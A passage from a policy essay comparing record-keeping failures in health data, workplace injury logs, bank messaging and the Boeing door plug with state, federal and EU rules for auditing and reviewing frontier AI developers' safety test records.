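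But the judges accepted that an employer who keeps exposing workers to an unsafe machine, or keeps sending them into danger without training, might be committing a continuing violation, because the danger persists. A model that the public is still using, but that never had its promised test, looks more similar to the unsafe machine than to the missing log entry. State courts also do not have to follow the D.C. Circuit when they interpret a state law.

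### From keeping logs to filing them

Electronic filing was a more practical answer for OSHA. A 2016 rule required larger workplaces, and smaller ones in dangerous industries, to send the agency data from their logs every year. The agency withdrew the most detailed part of the rule in 2019, before it had much effect, and reinstated a version of it in 2023. Since January 2024, workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain high-hazard industries have had to file the details of each case, while many others file only the yearly summary.

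Filing lets officials see the record before anything prompts an inspection. OSHA uses the summaries to choose workplaces to inspect. It mostly picks those with high injury rates, but it also inspects some that reported low rates, to check their figures, and some that failed to file.

Requiring employers to file reports with the government has not solved the problem of missing records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2021 that employers had filed nothing for more than half of the workplaces required to report. Still, filing lets an agency notice when an expected report has not arrived, which it could not do with a blank log kept in an employer's office.

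The early draft of SB 1047 had a filing duty of this kind. The closest equivalent in SB 53 is the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, but developers choose what to assess, so officials have no standard list of cases to expect.

### Wall Street's missing messages

Federal rules require securities firms to keep their business communications for at least three years. Supervisors at these firms must review a share of employees' messages, and examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the industry's own regulator inspect the archives. Neither the reviews nor the inspections caught a gap in the records across much of the industry.

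In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm had saved none of those messages. It agreed to pay the SEC $125 million, and the bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. According to the SEC, managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the firm's policy, had done the same on their personal phones.

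The gap came to light because the SEC was investigating other matters. J.P. Morgan Securities had received subpoenas and document requests in numerous investigations and had often responded without searching employees' personal devices. The SEC said this delayed its staff's access to evidence and in some instances permanently deprived them of it.

The SEC then checked other firms for the same problem by asking them to collect messages from the personal phones of a sample of staff, from junior to senior bankers. It found business messages on those phones throughout the industry. On 27 September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced another $710 million. Eight banking groups paid the SEC $125 million each.

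By the autumn of 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. The CFTC had imposed roughly $1.2 billion more, bringing the total above $3 billion. In January 2025, 12 more firms agreed to pay the SEC $63.1 million.

Supervisors could read the archive every week and find nothing wrong, because it contained only messages that employees had sent through approved channels. Investigators found the gap when they compared the archive with employees' phones. Someone checking an AI developer's test records would also need a second source, such as the logs of the computers that ran the tests.

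These cases also show how much the penalty for losing records matters. The SEC did not have to prove that the missing messages concealed fraud, because failing to keep them was itself the violation. A $125 million fine is 125 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, which has no penalty for losing redacted text.

Critics thought the campaign excessive. In 2024, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, questioned whether any firm could achieve the near-perfect compliance that the cases seemed to require, since no employer controls everything its staff type on their own phones. The objection is fair, and it would apply to an AI law that required developers to keep every internal message about safety. It is much weaker against a duty to keep a defined set of test results, which a company produces on its own machines.

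### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug tore out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a door-sized panel that fills an opening in the fuselage when the airline does not need it as an exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory to reach faulty rivets and closed it without the bolts.

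Boeing's procedures required a removal record whenever someone disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have listed the parts removed, the work needed to restore them and the inspections required afterwards. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that nobody had created one, and nobody inspected the plug after it was closed.

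Federal rules require an aircraft manufacturer to keep its quality records for at least five years, but this made no difference in the Boeing door plug case. Boeing told a Senate committee in March 2024 that its "working hypothesis" was that the records had never existed (Fortune, 2024). The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, testified that Boeing had repeatedly refused for two months to identify the employees who worked on door plugs.

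Investigators then asked for security video of the work. Boeing kept such footage for only 30 days and had recorded over it long before the accident, according to UPI (2024). None of the factory staff the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug. The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder had also lost audio of the accident, because it kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time.

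The investigators nevertheless worked out what had happened. Their preliminary report, from February 2024, included a photograph that Boeing employees had texted while discussing work on the cabin. It showed the plug closed, with no bolts in three of the four positions and insulation covering the fourth. Marks on the recovered plug were further evidence that bolts had been missing. The photograph, which someone happened to take, partly made up for the missing record, but it could not be used to identify the workers.

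The removal record would have helped investigators, and the factory's system would also have used it to call for an inspection of the bolts. Writing it was therefore a step in building the aircraft safely. An AI company's release checklist can also be a safety step if the software blocks a release until someone has filled in the result of each test. A record that staff can skip without anyone noticing gives much weaker protection.

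Officials had been reading Boeing's records for years. The removal procedure had a documented history of compliance problems going back at least ten years before the accident, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had repeatedly accepted Boeing's plans to correct them. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's audit planning and record systems could not identify recurring problems. It described the failures as "repetitive and systemic" in its press release on the findings, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

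An official who reads each report separately can accept a reasonable-looking fix every time without noticing that it is the fifth fix for the same problem. California, New York and Illinois could make the same mistake with AI incident reports, especially because each state collects its own.

### What the four cases have in common

| | What firms had to keep | Who read it, and when | What they found | Could officials punish the missing record? |
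|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health data | Risk analyses and security policies, for six years | Investigators after a breach, and auditors in 2012 and 2016–17 | 86% of a sample had no adequate risk analysis | Yes, but they rarely did after an audit |
| Injury logs | Each injury and a yearly summary, for five years | Inspectors on a visit, and now OSHA through yearly filing | Volks had left out injuries for more than four years | Only within six months |
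| Bankers' messages | Business communications, for at least three years | Supervisors and examiners, then investigators | Years of messages missing at more than 100 firms | Yes, with over $3 billion in penalties |
| Boeing | Records of removed parts, for at least five years | FAA auditors, then accident investigators | No record of the plug's removal | Yes, since the FAA can fine a manufacturer that breaks its approved procedures |

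In all four cases, the main problem was that firms had never made or captured the records, and longer retention would not have helped with that. Forgery played little part, which suggests that the hashes and timestamps described earlier would have solved few of these problems.

The narrow duty in the AI laws partly avoids this trouble, because a company can only redact a passage it has written, and so the record the duty protects always exists at the start. But a redacted passage usually contains a promise or a description, while the records missing in these four cases were evidence of what people had done: an analysis, an injury, a conversation and a removed part. An AI developer's equivalent records are its test results and logs, which the narrow duty mostly leaves out.

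Officials usually learned of the gaps because some event prompted them to look. The health audits were the clearest exception, and they uncovered more in one round than the office could handle. The SEC's inquiries fall in between, since an ordinary investigation exposed one bank and the agency then sampled the others. That may be the most realistic model for a state attorney general, who could cite one proven violation when asking every large developer for the same kind of record.

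Reading the records also did little good unless someone acted on the findings. The health office did not act on most of the serious problems it found, and the FAA accepted corrections that did not work. The SEC read records less systematically than either agency, but it imposed fines large enough for every bank to notice, and firms across the industry tightened their rules on personal phones.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

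These cases are all notorious, three of them because the records failed. Accident investigators and prosecutors also rely every day on records that firms kept properly, but those records are rarely the subject of reports. Only the health audits come close to a random sample, and even they tested areas where the office expected trouble. The cases show how record-keeping duties fail, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens.

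The number of firms is the most obvious difference. HIPAA and OSHA's rules each cover hundreds of thousands of organizations, so officials can never read more than a tiny fraction of the records. The laws on frontier AI cover perhaps a dozen large developers. One small team could read every redacted passage in the country, and the sampling that health regulators could not afford would be cheap. (Reading the full test records would take longer and would need specialists.)

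Having few firms to regulate also makes it harder to spot poor work. The health office could compare dozens of risk analyses and see which were unusually poor, but an official overseeing a few AI developers, each testing in its own way, has little to compare. Boeing is the closest match in this respect, as a huge company in a concentrated industry whose regulator depends heavily on the manufacturer's expertise. The FAA had engineers and inspectors dedicated to Boeing and still missed a problem that had lasted a decade, so close oversight can fail even when there are few enough firms to make it feasible.

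I think the maturity of the standards matters more. An inspector knows whether a broken arm belongs in an injury log, and an engineer knows that a door plug needs four bolts. The Security Rule is more flexible, requiring "reasonable and appropriate" protections, but the health office had a published checklist of 180 items for rating organizations. There is no agreed checklist for deciding whether a model is safe to release, or even for testing its knowledge of weapons. A state official could use a developer's records to find out whether it ran the test it promised, but might not be able to tell from them whether the test was any good.

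OSHA can demand that an employer complete an incomplete log because it knows what a complete one contains. An attorney general who thinks an AI developer's assessment is too shallow has no standard to enforce beyond the developer's own framework, which the developer can rewrite.

Harm is easier to see in the older industries. Hospitals must tell patients when thieves take their data, injured workers know they are injured, and a hole in an aircraft is obvious. These events also happen often enough to give officials regular reasons to read the records. The health office received 721 reports of large breaches in a single year. The AI laws concern disasters that have not happened and may never happen. Records that officials read only when an event prompts them to should therefore work worse for AI than for health data, unless incident reporting improves.

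Other differences favor the AI laws. A dentist's office gets little out of writing a risk analysis, which helps explain why so many health organizations had none. AI developers run tests partly to improve their products, so most of the results will exist, at least for a while, whether or not the law requires them. The tests also run on computers that can log them automatically, while a factory worker had to stop and fill in Boeing's removal record. Large developers also have far more money and technical skill than the typical organization in the health audits.

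Frontier developers also have more to lose from what their records contain. Volks saved a little effort by leaving its injury log blank. A bad test result could delay a developer's release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a leaked one could help somebody build a weapon. Both risks give developers reason to write less down and to resist showing records to officials, and regulators should take the second risk seriously. The banks' lost messages may be a better guide than Volks's blank log to how people behave under such pressure, because the employees who used WhatsApp were sophisticated, knew the rules, and had archiving software available.

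## Ways to add regular review

None of the three state laws requires an official to read a developer's unredacted records before something goes wrong. Illinois will have private auditors read them every year, the European Union has companies file full versions with a regulator, and Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Congress is considering a bill that combines several of these ideas.

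### Yearly audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, an Illinois act requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements. The company must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs. That should include test logs and release checklists, if the company still has them.

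In the earlier example, a company promised a 500-question weapons test, ran only 50 questions and released its model on 1 March 2028. An employee exposed this in June 2029, three months after California's usual deadline to sue for a penalty. An auditor who arrived in the summer of 2028 could read the redacted promise, ask for the full test results and find there were none. A report that autumn would leave California several months to sue. But the act sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company that hired its auditor in December might publish the report after the deadline.

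The report must describe any material deviation from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain what kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The company could black out the number of questions in its test, but it would struggle to justify hiding that it had run a shorter test than it promised.

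The developer must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The phrase "a frontier model" could mean any of the company's models, and a successful developer always has one on the market. On that reading, the five years would not begin until the company stopped offering frontier models.

The company may ban auditors from taking notes or copying material and require them to work on its premises. These limits reduce the risk of leaks but make an audit hard to check. Auditors of American public companies have to keep their working papers for seven years so that inspectors can review their work. An AI auditor in Illinois might leave with no written record of what the documents contained. The company could store the auditor's notes in its own building, which would protect its secrets and preserve the evidence, but the act does not require this.

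The shortage of qualified auditors is a more immediate problem. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial accounts but not for the safety of AI models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises developers to identify potential auditors before 2028. A mandate may be the only way to create enough demand for AI safety auditors, but the first audits will probably be uneven in quality.

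The auditor judges a company only against the act and the company's own framework, so a vague framework would make the audit easy to pass.

### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

In an Illinois audit, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Still, a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. California legislators considered two partial remedies in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organizations to certify AI models, and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct.

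The idea of approved verifiers has since reached Congress in the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors from both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model, welcomed the bill.

The bill defines a large frontier developer differently from the states, as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Such a company would need a yearly audit on nearly the same terms as in Illinois, but the audit would cover only the company's compliance with its own framework.

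The bill also has a stronger version of the narrow duty:

- A developer must keep redacted text for at least five years "from the date of such publication", which settles when the period begins.
- It must send the full document to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
- Failing to keep the text could cost up to $1 million for each day the violation continues, and smaller frontier developers could owe this penalty too.

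The bill is weaker in one respect, because it does not say that a redaction has to be necessary.

The bill would not require anyone to read the full documents. The Under Secretary's duty to review covers only incident reports and reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The bill provides no general funding for this work, and the fees it charges developers would pay only for running a registration system. The health-data audits stopped for lack of money even though Congress had required them.

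The closest reading would happen at very large developers, which the bill defines as those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate as well as whether it follows its framework, and would report at least every six months:

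1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives the company a signed opinion on whether those fixes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government its response, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

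In Illinois, the company receives the audit report first and decides what to redact before the state sees it. Under this part of the bill, the government sees the verifier's full report as soon as the company does. The verifier must also describe in the report any material limit on its access.

The company and the verifier must keep each full report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can see both on request. For the largest developers, this would restore access on request and much of the broad duty, since the supporting materials should include the tests the verifier relied on.

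However, the bill's list of violations that carry a penalty omits the subsections on keeping these records and showing them to officials. It does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, which imposes no duty on developers. The drafters may have cited the wrong subsection letter. As the bill stands, a court could not fine a company for losing its records, though it could order the company to keep them.

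The standard that verifiers would apply is a harder problem. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to submit their methods for approval and letting the government revoke their licenses if the methods become obsolete.

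Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would do this work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but with immunity, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license.

### Whether the federal bill would displace state laws

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action in the weeks that followed. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

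If the bill passed, it would displace most of the state duties that this regime depends on. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosing their safety practices, third-party audits or incident reports. A state would have a weak argument that an obligation enacted in 2025 is no longer "new", because the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them and, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors want uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state rules.

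An earlier draft would have blocked state laws for only three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The July bill has no end date.

The bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so California could still use its Unfair Competition Law and its investigative subpoenas. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive federal incident reports and verifiers' reports, and could sue for the federal penalties. They would not automatically receive the unredacted documents that companies send to the Under Secretary.

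The bill blocks state laws on three subjects, and record keeping is not one of them. A state could therefore argue that it may still require developers to keep test records, as long as it does not require them to disclose the records. This argument would do little to preserve the narrow duty, because that duty applies to redactions in documents that states could no longer make companies publish.

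### Filing with the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, including their testing process and results, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties. The law presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

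Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the European market. They may redact the copies of these documents they give the office only where national security law requires it. For the strongest of these models, they generally update the report at least every six months.

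For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model was asked and how it answered, and the AI Office can ask for more. None of the American laws requires anything similar. A reader could use the examples to spot a test that was far too easy or a grader who marked dangerous answers as harmless, though five examples cannot show that a score is right.

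Signatories must keep their safety documentation for ten years after they put the model on the market. In the earlier comparison, a company that released a model on 1 March 2027 would keep the documentation until March 2037, five years longer than under the narrow duty if that duty's five years run from publication.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model if the documents are not enough, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

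Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The act still requires the documentation from companies that don't sign, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

The AI Office might also collect reports faster than its staff can read them. Even then, filing has an advantage over the American rules, because a company must finish its report by a set time and cannot later replace it unnoticed.

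The EU regime may also help American investigators. EU confidentiality rules would probably stop the AI Office from passing a report to California's attorney general. But a company that has written a full report for the AI Office and promised to keep its safety documentation for ten years should still have its own copy, which California could subpoena. For developers that sell in Europe, the EU regime may preserve far more evidence than SB 53 does.

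### New York's power to require filing

New York's new AI office could create something similar. Under section 1429 of the replacement RAISE Act, it may consider requiring developers to send it their frontier AI frameworks and further information about safety incidents.

The section does not specify whether those frameworks must be unredacted. The legislature may well have meant the full text, since a rule requiring companies to send in a document already on their websites would achieve little. The act also allows redactions only when a developer "publishes" a document, and sending one privately to an office is not publication. Failing to send a document the act requires carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which would probably apply to a filing required by rule.

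The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to keep the records behind their yearly compliance statements for five years and to let its examiners see them on request. The department could adapt that rule for AI developers.

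A rule requiring companies to keep and file test records would be easier to challenge than one covering frameworks, because Section 1429 names frameworks but not test records. A developer would also point out that legislators had just repealed a duty to keep those records. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an agency's restrictions on smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on restrictions of their own. The office could reply that the section's list of examples is expressly not exhaustive.

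The office started by opening an online registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR access similar to its own staff's. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR employees to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

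OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

An evaluator with this kind of access can learn what a yearly auditor would miss. If a team cancels a test in February, the evaluator may hear the reason that week, before the company deletes the messages and while there is still time to run the test. Neither the narrow duty nor the broad one would preserve that conversation.

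The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right of access, whereas METR needs Anthropic's consent. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report might not get the same access again, and would know this while writing it. On the other hand, a company that expelled its evaluators after such a report would attract a lot of attention, and METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

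Even examiners with legal powers can fail to get problems fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

Resident evaluators could also help an attorney general indirectly. METR's office is in Berkeley, so California could subpoena its notes and staff. Companies may respond by limiting what evaluators can write down or take away, as Illinois allows them to do with auditors.

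### Random requests

An official could also request a few records at random, without suspecting anyone. Suppose a dozen developers each release four models a year, and an official picks six of the 48 releases and asks for the full record of one promised test for each. Each release would have a one-in-eight chance of being picked, and a company that skipped tests before all four of its releases would have about a 42% chance of facing at least one request. Even sampling this small could greatly increase deterrence, for the reasons given earlier.

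The official should ask for the test results within weeks of the release, before the company deletes its routine logs. If the results are already gone, the official can ask why while the staff who ran the test still remember it.

California's attorney general may not need a new law for regular review, because *Brovelli* allows subpoenas without any suspicion. New York requires some factual basis for a subpoena, so random requests there would be safer under a rule adopted by the new office. Illinois would probably need legislation.

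Requesting one test record by random draw treats every developer alike, which makes a claim of political retaliation hard to sustain. The request is also short and specific, which weakens the objection companies might raise that it is a fishing expedition. It reveals less than an audit, because a company could run the sampled test perfectly and neglect something that no test covers.

### Depositing hashes

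A regulator that does not want to hold secrets could hold only hashes, short strings that let it check later whether a file has changed. A company would file a hash of each test record, with a timestamp, on the day it releases a model, and would keep the records itself.

A deposit would also help expose missing records. If a company's framework promises six tests before every release and the company files only five hashes, an official without technical training can see that one is missing. Electronic filing helps OSHA spot missing records in the same way.

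The regulator could require a company to file a short plan before testing that states how many runs it intends to make. This would discourage the company from running a test ten times and filing only the best result. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. The company could still run secret practice tests, so the plan would make cheating riskier without ruling it out.

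The main weakness of depositing hashes is that nobody reads the records. A company could deposit the hash of a worthless test, and a regulator holding only hashes could not tell. Deposits would therefore work better if officials also requested records at random, because the hash would reveal any change the company made after learning which records were selected.

The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who reads | What they see | How often | Who gets the findings |
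|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit (from 2028) | Private auditor | Unredacted documents and other necessary material | Yearly | The company, then the state and public in redacted form |
| FRONTIER Act verifier (proposed) | Licensed private organization | Unredacted records, systems and staff | At least every six months | The government and the company together, then the public in redacted form |
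| EU code | AI Office | Full framework and model reports, with sample answers | At each release and update | The Commission, which can fine the company |
| New York filing rule (possible) | State AI office | Frameworks, perhaps unredacted | Depends on the rule | The state |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Roughly what Anthropic's staff see | Continuously | The public, with narrow redactions |
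| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organizations | Whatever their agreed scope covers | Depends on the agreement | The public, with redactions and possible delays |
| Random requests (possible) | State officials | The full record of a few tests | A sample of releases | The attorney general |
| Hash deposit (possible) | Nobody, unless an investigation begins | Only the hashes | At each release | A regulator holds the hashes |

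### What regular review would cost

The designs that rely on state officials need experts the states mostly do not yet employ. New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI office only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Attorney General Letitia James created a separate AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). That unit must also protect New Yorkers' safety and privacy from AI more generally (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit*, 2026), so frontier records will be only part of its work.

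California may be gaining some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report with Singer, Ziosi and others, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports.

Money should be less of an obstacle than it was for the health regulators. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their acts. If a review team cost $6 million a year and twelve companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, or at most 0.1% of its revenue. Hiring is a harder problem, because the people best able to judge a weapons test can earn far more at the companies they would be reviewing. The three states could share a team, perhaps using the channel for confidential reports that Narayan proposes.

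The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to filing than to the other designs, because one office would hold every developer's full frameworks and test reports, and stolen test questions about weapons cannot be made secret again. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new federal office would hold the unredacted version of every redacted document. The bill exempts verifiers' reports from public-records requests but has no such exemption for these documents, so they would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets and similar material.

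If officials read the sensitive pages at the company, they need to keep only the framework with its thresholds, a list of the tests the company ran, and the hashes. The test questions and the model's dangerous answers can stay at the company. This makes review slower, but with about a dozen developers the travel would be manageable.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A reviewer under time pressure will check that each document exists, is signed and has the right headings, and companies will learn to produce documents that pass. Some of the health organizations sent auditors template manuals that nobody had adapted. An AI developer could similarly submit a well-written assessment of a weak test. More frequent review might make this worse if staff prepare for reviews instead of testing the model.

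Reviewers can resist this by reading a few records closely instead of skimming them all. For one release, a reviewer could compare the test report with the logs from the computers that ran the test, read some of the model's answers, and ask the staff involved what they would have done with another month. The SEC found the banks' missing messages in much the same way. Illinois's auditors will have the right to see any material they reasonably need, but the act lets them decide how closely to look.
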